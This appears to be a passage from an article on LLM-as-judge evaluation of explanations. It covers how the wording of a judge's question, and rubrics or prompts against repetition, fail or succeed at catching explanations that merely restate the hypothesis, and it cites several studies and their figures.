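The question a judge is asked can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models rated explanations of why someone's request was denied. An explanation counted as useful if changing the facts it named would get the request allowed. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Given one useful and one useless explanation, they would rate the useful one higher only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. When asked what would happen if those facts changed, one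 judge reached 97% on the same measure.

A judge that is asked a vague question will probably accept a restatement. The restatement "A woman is playing an instrument" is correct, relevant and consistent with the premise, so a judge asked only about those properties would be right to answer "yes". To detect the restatement, the evaluator has to ask whether the explanation gives a reason that the hypothesis does not already contain.

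Judges could also learn to recognise the typical form of a circular argument without understanding the fault. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) raises this concern about fallacy tests in general. Its materials include valid arguments on the same topics as the fallacious ones, but in a different style of reasoning. A comparable control for restatement would be a good explanation that repeats its conclusion at the end. A judge that flags every repeated conclusion would wrongly reject it.

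### What instructions against repetition forbid

Developers often try to prevent empty explanations with prompts that forbid repetition, but many of these instructions don't cover restating the hypothesis. In the EVADE study, for example, Zuo and colleagues told models not to "repeat or paraphrase the same idea in different words", a rule that applied only to repetition between explanations in a list.

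Models did not always follow even this instruction. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 5.9 explanations per label, more than twice as many as any of the other three models, and its explanations were the most similar in wording.

Zuo and colleagues then had the models check the explanations by estimating the probability that each reason "makes sense for the label". This wording would not exclude a restatement either. When the models judged one explanation at a time, their average estimates ranged from .71 to .85. When they saw the explanations from all four models together, the averages fell to between .38 and .70. The researchers suspect that the long prompts overwhelmed the smaller models, though seeing a better reason may make an empty one easier to recognise.

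The rubric in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) has a "repetition" category, which covers whether an explanation unnecessarily repeats points or phrases. The sample answer for this category is about similar points made at different steps. A one-sentence restatement of the hypothesis would pass, because it makes its only point once. The rubric's informativeness category, which covers whether an explanation gives meaningful and relevant details, is better suited to catching it.

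TREEWISE instructs the language model that the inferences it draws from documents "should NOT simply restate the hypothesis". One of the prompts used later, for writing decompositions, does not include this instruction. It calls for minimal "information loss" between the hypothesis and the proposed facts, and a restatement loses no information.

*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of explanations for why a claim is true or false, offers a more precise wording for judges. It uses a Qwen3 model to rate informativeness from 1 to 5, defined as whether the explanation provides "new knowledge beyond the claim itself". A developer could test any judge with this definition by mixing copied and reworded claims in with the real explanations. A judge that applies the definition correctly should give every copied or reworded claim a 1.
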